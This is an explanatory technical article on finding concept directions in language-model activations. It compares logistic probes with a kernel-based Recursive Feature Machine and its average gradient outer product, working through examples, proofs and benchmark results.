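# Using nonlinear learners to find linear concept directions in model layers

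## Activations, concepts and linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use probes to learn what information a model's inner layers contain, and to build low-compute detectors of things like toxic requests or invented facts. Invented facts are called hallucinations, a term for output that conflicts with its source or that no available knowledge can verify. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng et al., 2023), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, includes a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. It pairs the right answer, "Conservative", with a plausible false one, "Labour Party". Suppose we give a language model the question and one of the two answers, and record the numbers from one of its middle layers. A probe would have to predict from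 those numbers alone whether the answer is the false one.

The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) instead train a nonlinear predictor on the activations, extract the few directions on which its predictions depend most, and fit a simple final predictor to those directions alone. In several of their variants the final predictor is linear, so it is not obvious why a nonlinear learner should choose the directions.

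### What a layer's activations are

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Each layer mixes information from the earlier text into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

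The activations are the vector of k numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. A prompt of T tokens therefore yields a table with T rows and k columns at every layer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a k of 4,096, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces about 6.5 million numbers. Beaglehole and colleagues keep only the row of the last token. In models of this type, a token's vector can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. This leaves one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer and prompt, written *a* from here on.

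A single entry of *a* seldom has a meaning that a person could name. One proposed reason is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so spreads each feature over many entries (summarised in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore look for directions rather than individual entries.

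### What a labelled dataset looks like

In this literature, a concept is any property of a text that people can label. The training data are prompts, each with a label *y* that is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The label can also be a graded number, such as the star rating of a product review.

HaluEval contains two kinds of examples. For 30,000 of them, Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to write false answers, dialogue turns and summaries, then had it select the more plausible of two candidates. The other 5,000 are ordinary ChatGPT responses to user queries. Three people judged each response, and a majority labelled 977 of them (19.5%) "hallucinated". Li and colleagues had picked the queries on which repeated ChatGPT responses differed most, so 19.5% is not a general rate of hallucination.

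With such data, the activations come from a model processing an answer it did not write, often one that ChatGPT made false on purpose. A probe trained on them detects false text in the input. Whether it also works when the same model makes something up needs a separate test.

Datasets for other concepts can be much smaller. To distinguish Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton, Beaglehole and colleagues took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and before each one asked whether the fact was about Isaac Newton. They report using as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept. *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* (2026), an MIT News article about a later version of the work published in *Science*, describes a typical training set as 100 prompts related to the concept and 100 unrelated ones.

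With 200 examples and 4,096 weights, some weighted sum will fit almost any assignment of labels perfectly, including random labels. A perfect fit on the training examples is therefore very weak evidence that a weighted sum captures the concept, and the result depends heavily on how a method chooses among the many weighted sums that fit.

### Directions and the logistic probe

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products to get one number. For example, with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) projects to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The activation (5, 2.5) also projects to 5. Projection keeps only the position along the direction, so any predictor that receives only the projection must treat these two activations as identical.

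The logistic probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

where *p* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, *w* is a vector of weights with one entry per activation, *b* is a constant and *w · a* is the weighted sum. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the cross-entropy loss small, which is the average of −log *p* over examples with the concept and −log(1 − *p*) over examples without it. A confident wrong prediction thus costs far more than a hesitant one. For more than two classes, as Bartoszcze and colleagues set out, the probe keeps one weight vector per class and replaces the logistic function with the softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

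The logistic probe projects each activation onto the direction of *w* and converts the result into a probability. Researchers also use this direction, *w* divided by its length, as a concept vector, which they take to represent the concept. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe for whether a model's output is in French. The log-odds of French are a linear function of the representation, so one can interpret the weights as representing the English/French distinction. Researchers can then track how far the activations for new texts project onto the concept vector, or add a multiple of the vector to the activations to change what the model writes, which is called steering.

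Two simpler methods find a concept vector without a classifier. Difference in means takes the average activation of the examples with the concept and subtracts the average activation of those without it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. To find a concept vector with PCA, Beaglehole and colleagues pair examples with and without the concept, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, randomly flip the signs of these differences, and take the direction along which they vary most. Neither method works with graded labels.

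### The hypothesis behind concept vectors

Searching for a concept's direction makes sense only if the concept has one. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This wording comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, to which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis. The strong form covers all the features a network uses and the weak form covers only some of them, and both remain hypotheses.

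A successful linear probe is limited evidence that a layer represents a concept as a direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Classes are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activations tells them apart, which is what a probe tests. A concept is a direction in the stricter sense only if changing the concept, and nothing else, always moves the activation along the same line. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes features that a layer stores linearly from features that a linear decoder can recover, and finds a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can achieve. So even if concepts are directions in the activations, a linear learner may not be the best tool for finding them.

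*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but grants that single directions approximate some features well. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week among the counterexamples, since some models arrange them in a circle. A circle needs two directions, which is one reason to want a method that can return more than one.

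### The two-stage method

The method of Beaglehole and colleagues runs as follows.

1. At each layer, train a nonlinear predictor that maps the last token's activations to the label. Theirs is the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which alternates between fitting a predictor and reweighting its inputs.
2. From each trained predictor, extract *m* directions of length 1. They come from the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix that summarises which changes in the input move the prediction most.
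3. Project the activations on these directions, which leaves *m* numbers per layer.
4. Optionally, join the numbers from all L layers into one list of L × m numbers.
5. Fit a final predictor, the readout, to this short list and the labels.

The variants with a linear final predictor keep just one direction per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined list then has 32 entries, compared with 131,072 for the full last-token activations. Other variants keep between one and six directions, depending on the dataset. The paper's pseudo-code fits the final predictor on validation examples that are not used to train the layer predictors. This is sensible because a flexible predictor can fit its training labels almost perfectly, and its directions would then look more informative on those examples than on new ones.

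A line of algebra makes the opening puzzle sharper. Take one layer, directions *c₁* to *cₘ*, and a linear readout with weights *u₁* to *uₘ*. The score is

u₁(c₁ · a) + … + uₘ(cₘ · a) + b = (u₁c₁ + … + uₘcₘ) · a + b

and the right-hand side is a single weighted sum of the original activations. The finished detector is one that logistic regression could have arrived at by itself. On the training examples it cannot even achieve a lower cross-entropy than an unpenalised logistic probe, because that probe searches over all weighted sums and the readout only over those it can build from *m* directions.

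Any advantage in detection at a single layer must therefore appear on new examples, and it most likely comes from restricting the readout to one or two weights. Such a readout has little room to fit accidents of the training set, provided that the nonlinear learner has found good directions. Beaglehole and colleagues expect the learner to help when the label depends on only a few directions in the activations, and either the dependence is nonlinear or more than one direction is needed. But in those cases a linear readout can also lose information that the learner found. If a concept is present at both ends of a direction and absent in the middle, no single threshold on the projection can separate the two cases, so the last step must be nonlinear too. A nonlinear predictor is much easier to fit on two numbers than on 4,096, and some of their variants use a second RFM for this step.

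A detector that uses 32 layers has more information than a logistic probe on one layer, so a fair comparison must give logistic regression all the layers too. Beaglehole and colleagues include such a version, which uses logistic regression at both stages.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Comparisons between probes depend on the score one uses, above all when one class is rare. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the detector classifies correctly. F1 combines two other shares: precision, the fraction of flagged examples that really have the concept, and recall, the fraction of examples with the concept that the detector flags. It is their harmonic mean:

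F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn example with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly drawn example without it, with ties counting half.

Suppose a probe scores ten answers. The two hallucinated ones get 0.45 and 0.30, one sound answer gets 0.40, and the other seven get 0.20 or less. The probe correctly scores the hallucinated answer higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer.

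| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer the score 0.10, flags above 0.50 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| The probe, flags above 0.50 | 80% | 0 | 0.94 |
| The probe, flags above 0.25 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Accuracy and F1 cannot distinguish the useless detector in the top row from a good probe with a badly placed threshold. AUROC can, but it doesn't help choose the threshold needed to run the detector. On HaluEval's 5,000 human-labelled responses, even a detector that never flags anything would be 80.5% accurate.

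On balanced data, a detector can get an F1 of 0.67 without having learned anything. If half the examples have the concept and the detector flags every example, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

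## How a kernel learner finds directions: a constructed example

In the two-stage method, the directions come from the slopes of a fitted predictor. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new activation vector from its similarity to the training examples. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed RFM after arguing that neural networks learn features in a similar way. RFM addresses a weakness of ordinary kernel methods, which measure similarity by the same rule whatever the label is.

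### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to any two inputs. The Laplace kernel is

K(a, a′) = exp(−‖a − a′‖ / h)

where ‖a − a′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two activation vectors and *h* is a positive number called the bandwidth. Identical vectors have similarity 1, and vectors at distance *h* have similarity 0.37. Given *n* training examples, the predictor is

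f(a) = α₁K(a, a₁) + … + αₙK(a, aₙ)

so each training example contributes a bump centred on itself, whose height αᵢ may be negative. Training finds the heights by solving *n* linear equations,

(S + λI) α = y

where *S* is the n × n table of similarities between training examples, *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), *y* is the list of labels, and λ is the ridge, a number of zero or more.

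Suppose there is a single input and h = 1, with one training example at 0 labelled 0 and another at 1 labelled 1. With no ridge, the heights are −0.43 and 1.16, and the predictor returns exactly 0 at the first example, 1 at the second, and 0.44 halfway between them. With λ = 1, the heights shrink to −0.10 and 0.52, and the prediction at the second example falls from 1 to 0.48. A larger ridge therefore makes the predictor follow individual labels less closely, which helps if some of them are wrong. The original RFM has no ridge and matches every training label exactly.

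The bandwidth h has to match the scale of the distances in the data. Two random vectors of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers lie about √2,000 ≈ 45 apart. With h = 1, their similarity would be about e⁻⁴⁵, and the predictor would return almost 0 everywhere except at the training examples. With h = 10,000, nearly every similarity would exceed 0.99, and the predictor could separate examples only by using large heights, which the ridge penalizes. A bandwidth near the square root of the number of inputs avoids both problems. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses that square root as the bandwidth for the Laplace kernel in its simulations, with a ridge of 0.000001.

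### The RFM loop

The ordinary distance gives every direction the same importance. RFM puts a k × k matrix *M* inside it:

‖a − a′‖ₘ = √((a − a′)ᵀ M (a − a′))

If *M* is diagonal, each entry weights the squared difference in one activation, and an entry of 0 removes that activation from the comparison. A matrix with nonzero entries off the diagonal can weight or remove any direction in the same way. The algorithm learns *M* as follows.

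1. Set *M* to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression with the current *M*.
3. At each training example, compute the gradient gᵢ, the vector of *k* slopes of *f* with respect to the activations.
4. Compute the average gradient outer product (AGOP), G = (1/n)(g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ). The entry in row *r* and column *s* is the average product of the *r*-th and *s*-th slopes.
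5. Replace *M* by *G* and return to step 2.

After the last round, the top eigenvectors of *M* are the directions. For any direction *v*, vᵀGv is the average of (gᵢ · v)², which is the mean squared slope of the predictor along *v*. The top eigenvector is the direction that maximizes this value, and each later eigenvector maximizes it among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Reversing the sign of every gradient leaves *G* unchanged, so the AGOP does not determine the sign of a direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes the RFM concept vector as the top eigenvector of the AGOP. Logistic weights point towards the concept, but the eigenvector needs an extra step that chooses its sign from the labels.

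The gradient of a kernel predictor also has an exact formula:

∇f(a) = −(1/h) · M · Σᵢ αᵢ K(a, aᵢ) (a − aᵢ) / ‖a − aᵢ‖ₘ

Every gradient is *M* times some other vector, so once *M* gives a direction zero weight, the slope along it is zero in all later rounds and its weight stays at zero. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by adding a small multiple of the identity to the AGOP. They also rescale *M* in every round so that its diagonal sums to the number of inputs, because multiplying *M* by 4 would double all distances, which has the same effect as halving the bandwidth.

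With one round, the result is the AGOP of an ordinary kernel predictor. More rounds concentrate the weight on fewer directions, which helps if the early gradients were roughly right and hurts if they were misleading. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a version of the algorithm for tabular data, usually runs at most 10 rounds and keeps the round that predicts best on validation data. The paper also describes a gentler update that sets *M* to the square root of the AGOP, so a direction with 100 times the mean squared slope gets only 10 times the weight.

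### Which direction logistic regression finds

Let p(a) be the true probability that a text with activations *a* has the concept. Kernel ridge regression minimises squared error, so its *f* estimates *p*. With unlimited data, the logistic probe's weights also depend on the gradients of *p*, but only through their average, at least for Gaussian activations.

To derive this, write s(w · a + b) for the probe's output, where *s* is the logistic function. At the minimum of the expected cross-entropy, the derivatives with respect to *b* and *w* are zero:

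E[s(w · a + b) − p(a)] = 0 and E[(s(w · a + b) − p(a)) a] = 0

Together these equations imply that the probe's output and the true probability have the same covariance with every activation. Stein's lemma turns covariances into gradients. If *a* is Gaussian with covariance matrix *C*, then for any smooth function *q*,

Cov(a, q(a)) = C · E[∇q(a)]

The gradient of the probe's output is s′(w · a + b) times *w*. Applying the lemma to both functions gives C · E[s′(w · a + b)] w = C · E[∇p(a)], and if *C* is invertible,

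w = E[∇p(a)] / E[s′(w · a + b)]

The denominator is positive, so *w* points along the average gradient of the class probability. Linear regression on the 0/1 labels gives the average gradient itself. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) states a more general identity for standard normal inputs, which relates every coefficient in a polynomial expansion of a function to an average derivative.

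The AGOP contains this average and something more. Writing ḡ for the mean of the gradients,

G = ḡḡᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ

The first term is the outer product of the average gradient ḡ with itself, and the second is the covariance of the gradients. Suppose raising an activation makes the concept more likely in half the texts and less likely in the other half. The slopes cancel in ḡ, and the logistic weight is zero, but the second term contains the squares of the slopes, which don't cancel.

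The split of *G* into two terms is exact for any data, but the formula for the logistic weights needs Gaussian activations, and real activations are not Gaussian. For example, if texts with and without the concept form two separate clouds, the pooled activations cannot be Gaussian even if each cloud is. The formula is therefore a guide to what a logistic probe tends to miss, and the probe's weights on real data can differ from the formula's.

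### An example with three inputs

Take three independent standard normal inputs and the function

f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

*f* can represent the strength of a concept that depends linearly on x₁ and also on whether x₂ and x₃ agree in sign. Its gradient is (1, 2x₃, 2x₂). Since x₂ and x₃ average 0, the average gradient is (1, 0, 0). The mean squares of the three slopes are 1, 4 and 4, and the average products of different slopes are all 0, so the AGOP of *f* is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 4, 4). Linear regression finds x₁, and the top two directions of the AGOP are x₂ and x₃.

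The variance of *f* is 5, with x₁ contributing 1 and 2x₂x₃ contributing 4. A linear fit on all three inputs explains 1/5 of the variance. A linear readout on the top two AGOP directions explains none, because 2x₂x₃ has zero covariance with x₂ and with x₃. So RFM could find the two most influential directions perfectly and still explain less variance than linear regression if its final predictor is linear. A nonlinear readout explains 4/5 of the variance on the same two directions and all of it on all three inputs.

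Swapping the coefficients reverses the order. For f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃, the average gradient is (2, 0, 0) and the AGOP is diag(4, 1, 1). The top direction is now x₁, the one that linear regression finds.

| Share of variance explained | x₁ + 2x₂x₃ | 2x₁ + x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit on all inputs | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Linear readout on the top AGOP direction | 0 | 4/5 |
| Linear readout on the top two AGOP directions | 0 | 4/5 |
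| Nonlinear readout on all three | 1 | 1 |

The result is similar when the label records only whether *f* is positive. For *f* = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, flipping the signs of x₂ and x₃ together leaves the label unchanged, so a logistic probe trained on unlimited data gives both inputs zero weight. It predicts from the sign of x₁ alone and is right about 73% of the time, although the three inputs fully determine the label.

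The AGOP diag(1, 4, 4) has eigenvalue 4 for every direction in the plane spanned by x₂ and x₃. An algorithm could therefore return u = (x₂ + x₃)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₃)/√2 instead of x₂ and x₃. Either pair describes the function correctly, since 2x₂x₃ = u² − v². The AGOP identifies the plane but does not determine which direction in it, if any, is the concept.

The ranking also depends on units. If we record x₁ on a scale that makes its values ten times smaller, the same function becomes 10x₁ + 2x₂x₃, its AGOP becomes diag(100, 4, 4), and x₁ moves from last place to first. An unpenalised linear fit would make the same predictions with either scale. The AGOP measures how steeply the function changes per unit, so a direction can rank high even if the activations hardly vary along it and it explains little of the label.

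### Older methods on the same example

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone probed language models. They wanted to find the few projections of many variables that an outcome depends on, and several of their methods behave differently on x₁ + 2x₂x₃.

Average derivative estimation, which Härdle and Stoker published in 1989, estimates the average gradient and so finds only x₁. In 1991 Li introduced sliced inverse regression, which sorts the examples by outcome, cuts them into slices, averages the inputs within each slice, and finds the directions along which these averages vary. For any value of *f*, (x₂, x₃) is as likely as (−x₂, −x₃), so both inputs average zero in every slice and the method misses x₂ and x₃. A yes/no label gives only two slices, so the method can then return only one direction. Li's later method of principal Hessian directions averages second derivatives.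 It finds x₂ and x₃ but misses x₁, because all second derivatives of *f* involving x₁ are zero.

The outer product of gradients method, which Xia and others developed in 2002, recovers all three. It fits a small linear regression around each data point and averages the outer products of the slopes. In 2014 Trivedi and others gave a consistent estimator of the expected gradient outer product, which the AGOP approximates with a finite sample. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also point to a precedent for the loop, an earlier estimator by Hristache and others. It alternates between estimating a function along with its gradient and updating the relevant directions, but uses local averaging where RFM uses kernel regression.

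### Why a linear readout is still a linear probe

For one layer, the previous section showed that a linear readout of projections is a single weighted sum of the activations. The same holds when the readout uses several layers. Let c_ℓⱼ be direction *j* at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the activations there and u_ℓⱼ the readout's weights. The score is

Σ_ℓ Σⱼ u_ℓⱼ (c_ℓⱼ · a_ℓ) + b = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · a_ℓ + b, where w_ℓ = Σⱼ u_ℓⱼ c_ℓⱼ

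The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the joined activations plus a constant, so the detector is a linear probe on all the layers together, no matter how nonlinear the procedure that produced the directions was. In the example above, the best linear fit explains 1/5 of the variance, so a linear readout can't explain more than that with any choice of directions.

A gain over a logistic probe with access to the same layers must therefore come from a nonlinear readout or from better estimation when there are few examples and many activations. An ordinary penalty on the weights also improves estimation, so the interesting possibility is that RFM's reweighting improves it more.

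Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) study the simplest case in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, replacing the kernel with a linear predictor. They note that factoring the predictor into learned features and a readout adds no new linear predictors and changes only how heavily the fit penalises each direction. Ridge regression on reweighted inputs minimises the squared error plus λ wᵀM⁻¹w, so directions with larger weights in *M* are penalised less. Over many rounds, the procedure converges to the minimum of the squared error plus a smoothed trace norm of the coefficients. The trace norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and penalising it favours solutions in which many outputs share a few directions.

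This benefit requires several outputs. With one yes/no concept, the coefficient matrix has a single row, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the trace norm is the length of that row. Ridge regression penalises the squared length instead, but both penalties give the same family of solutions as λ varies. A linear RFM trained on one concept therefore cannot find a direction that well-tuned ridge regression would miss. If RFM estimates the direction of a single concept better than a tuned linear method, the improvement must come from the nonlinearity of its kernel.

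### How reweighting can help with few examples

Suppose there are 1,000 independent standard normal inputs and the label depends only on the first three, through x₁ + 2x₂x₃. For two random examples, the expected squared difference in each input is 2, so the expected squared distance between them is 2,000. The three relevant inputs account for 6 of that 2,000, or 0.3%.

At the start, a kernel predictor therefore compares examples almost entirely on irrelevant inputs. A training example that exactly matches a new one on all three relevant inputs lies at a distance of about 44.65, compared with 44.72 for an average example. Distances between random pairs vary by about 1 in either direction, far more than this difference of 0.07, so even the matching example gets almost no extra influence on the prediction.

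After an ideal step, *M* has the entries 1, 4 and 4 for the relevant inputs and zero for the rest. The expected squared distance is then 18, all of it from those three inputs, so the learner only has to fit a function of three variables. A few hundred examples can cover three dimensions fairly well, but no realistic number can cover 1,000.

A real update leaves some weight on the irrelevant inputs. If it adds 0.01 to every diagonal entry as a safeguard, the relevant inputs have a total weight of 9.03 and the 997 others have a total of 9.97. The relevant inputs' share of the squared distance rises from 0.3% to just under half. Refitting with these distances should give better gradients, and the next update can raise the share again.

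Radhakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks, each with 27,648 pixel values. They drew a small star in one corner of each picture, coloured black or white according to the class. An ordinary kernel predictor fitted all the training labels but classified only 55.8% of new images correctly. After several RFM rounds, accuracy on new images reached 100%, and the star's pixels dominated the learned matrix. The reweighting clearly worked here, with many inputs and few examples. But the predictor had learned to recognise a mark the researchers had planted, so its high score doesn't show that it learned what a truck looks like. The star's colour is also a linear feature, which logistic regression might have found as well, so the experiment shows an advantage over a fixed kernel but doesn't establish one over a linear probe.

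RFM's gain over a fixed kernel is smaller on ordinary data. Across 121 tabular classification datasets, RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for ridge regression with a fixed Laplace kernel. These datasets have about 29 inputs on average, so irrelevant inputs add much less distance for RFM to remove than they would in a layer of 4,096 activations.

### What researchers have proved

The ideal step assumed that the first fit already had the right gradients, but a predictor with accurate gradients would hardly need improving. In their 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues prove that the top directions of the AGOP can be accurate while the predictor is still poor, so the reasoning need not be circular.

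Their setting has *k* independent inputs, each −1 or 1, and a label that is a polynomial function of a few projections plus noise. Given between kᵖ and kᵖ⁺¹ examples, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the polynomial up to degree *p*. But if that part depends on all the relevant directions, the top eigenvectors of the AGOP converge to them as *k* grows, under some technical conditions. One of their test functions is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where *z* is the projection onto an unknown direction. Predicting it accurately with a fixed kernel takes on the order of k⁴ examples, or 100 million for 100 inputs, while finding the direction takes somewhat more than *k*. In simulations with 100 inputs, the angle between the estimated and true directions became small while the prediction error was still large, and further RFM rounds reduced both.

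This supports using a kernel predictor only as a source of directions, but it gives less support for using one to find several directions. For sample sizes between *k* and k², the theorem concerns the degree-1 part of the function. A degree-1 function has the same gradient everywhere, so its AGOP has only one direction, which linear regression also estimates. The guarantee for two or more directions starts above k² examples, which is about 17 million for 4,096 activations.

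Zhu and colleagues (2025) find that fewer examples are enough for a variant that uses only the diagonal of the AGOP and so reweights individual inputs. Their bound depends on the polynomial's leap complexity, which is the largest number of new inputs any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1 because each term adds one new input, and slightly more than √k examples per round are enough to learn it. Once the variant has put weight on x₁ and x₂, x₃ becomes easier to detect, and then x₄.

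The example x₁ + 2x₂x₃ has leap 2, because x₂ and x₃ appear only as a product and neither has any linear effect. The requirement rises to slightly more than k¹·⁵ examples per round, about 32,000 for 1,000 inputs. With a few thousand examples, the slopes of the first fit mostly reflect x₁. The loop would then increase the weight on x₁ and shrink the weights on x₂ and x₃ along with those on the 997 irrelevant inputs. Its top direction would be x₁, as in logistic regression, although the AGOP of the true function, diag(1, 4, 4), gives more weight to x₂ and x₃. When data are scarce, RFM can most easily add directions that already have some linear effect on the label.

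These thresholds describe how the amount of data needed grows with *k* under idealised conditions, and they are not meant for choosing a sample size. Activations are correlated, so a layer may behave as if it had far fewer than 4,096 inputs, which would reduce the data needed. The assumptions of the 2026 theorem also exclude the Laplace kernel, which is not smooth enough at its peak, though Zhu and colleagues use it in some of their simulations.

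The 2025 proofs also draw new examples for every round, whereas a probe usually reuses one fixed dataset. Zhu and colleagues report that new examples were essential in their experiments on functions like the four-input one above. When they applied a random rotation to 200 inputs, so that the full AGOP had to find that function's directions, the algorithm recovered them gradually but took about 40 rounds instead of 10. For the linear version, Cheng and colleagues show that reusing data is harmless because the error in the learned matrix stays on the order of √(k/n) and does not accumulate from round to round. With 4,096 activations and 200 prompts, √(k/n) is about 4.5, far too large for the bound to be informative.

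### xRFM and features that matter only sometimes

The AGOP averages over all training examples, which hides differences between groups of them. *xRFM*, by Beaglehole and colleagues, illustrates this with a function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. In the AGOP of a single RFM, all seven inputs appear relevant, even though the function depends on only four of them for any given example.

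They solve this by dividing the data before the final fit. They train an RFM for one round on a random subsample, project all the examples onto its top AGOP direction, and split them at the median. They repeat this within each half until no group exceeds a maximum size, typically 60,000 examples, and then train a separate RFM in each group. In the constructed example, the first split falls on x₀, and the RFMs on either side find the right three inputs. Splitting also makes large datasets manageable, since the computation needed to solve the kernel equations grows faster than the square of the number of examples.

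On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets, xRFM had the lowest error of 32 methods across the 100 regression tasks and ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. It also significantly outperformed the original RFM on the regression tasks. Part of the improvement may come from changes that particularly suit tables. Beaglehole and colleagues used tuning to choose between the full AGOP and its diagonal, because a table column, such as a house's longitude, usually has a meaning of its own. Single activations seldom do, so there is more reason to use the full matrix when probing a language model.

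A concept dataset may also be too small for xRFM to split. A few hundred prompts all fit into one group, so xRFM reduces to a single tuned RFM. If the label "hallucinated" covers wrong dates in some prompts and invented people in others, and these errors depend on different directions, that RFM's top eigenvector may blend those directions.

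## Neural-network probes and the Othello board

A small neural network trained on the same activations can also supply directions, because it has gradients just as a kernel predictor does. Researchers used such networks to probe a model trained on the board game Othello, and the results at first seemed to show that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Later, a linear probe trained with different labels worked just as well.

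### A small network in place of the kernel

A two-layer network with *H* hidden units computes

f(a) = v₁φ(w₁ · a + b₁) + … + v_Hφ(w_H · a + b_H) + b

Each hidden unit projects the activations onto its own weight vector wⱼ, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function φ. φ is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent, in many small steps that lower the loss.

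Stacking the weight vectors as rows gives an H × k matrix *W*. One way to extract directions is to take the top eigenvectors of WᵀW = w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_Hw_Hᵀ, which are the directions the hidden units weight most heavily. Another is to compute the AGOP of *f*, as with the kernel. The gradient is

∇f(a) = Σⱼ vⱼ φ′(wⱼ · a + bⱼ) wⱼ

With ReLU, φ′ is 1 if the unit's input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active units.

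The AGOP is a safer source of directions than WᵀW because WᵀW ignores the output weights vⱼ. If we multiply one ReLU unit's wⱼ and bⱼ by 10 and divide its vⱼ by 10, the network's predictions and AGOP stay the same, but the unit's contribution to WᵀW grows a hundredfold.

The choice of which output to differentiate still matters. A yes/no classifier usually passes *f* through the logistic function to get a probability *p*, and the gradient of *p* is p(1 − p) times the gradient of *f*. The AGOP squares this factor, so an example with p = 0.5 gets about 640 times as much weight as one with p = 0.99 and the same gradient of *f*. Differentiating *f* instead of *p* avoids this.

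Random starting weights also affect the network's gradients, even after training. Plain gradient descent changes each wⱼ only by adding multiples of the training activations. With 200 prompts and 4,096 activations per prompt, *W* therefore keeps its random initial values along at least 3,896 directions perpendicular to the training activations, and these values enter every gradient. A kernel predictor that starts from the ordinary distance avoids this problem, since its gradient at a training example is a combination of differences between training examples. Starting the network's first layer near zero makes the leftover random values small.

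RFM also did better than neural networks on the 121 tabular datasets that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used to test it. The networks averaged 79.4% accuracy, 6 points below RFM, and took 5 hours to train, compared with 40 minutes for RFM.

### The neural feature ansatz

The rescaling example shows that WᵀW and the AGOP can differ a great deal for the same function. In practice, training tends to make them similar. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed this as the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an assumed form that one then tests. Their 2022 preprint states it as plain proportionality for every layer of a trained network, with the gradients taken with respect to that layer's input:

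WᵀW ∝ G

The exponent on the AGOP here is 1. The version published in *Science* in 2024 instead uses WᵀW ∝ G^α, with a proposed α of 1/2, according to Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. The exponent doesn't change the directions, because a positive power of *G* has the same eigenvectors in the same order. According to *How do neural networks learn?*, the University of California San Diego's announcement of the *Science* version, the formula also describes how the language model GPT-2 learns features.

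A network with two linear layers shows where 1/2 comes from. It computes f(a) = W₂W₁a, so its gradient is the same everywhere and G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. Suppose the layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this property if it holds at the start. Substituting gives

G = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and so W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/2). Tansley and colleagues extend the proof to *L* linear layers, where the exponent is 1/L. The exponent of 1 applies in other settings. For example, Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove it for two linear layers when the second stays fixed at random values, the first starts at zero and the hidden layer is extremely wide.

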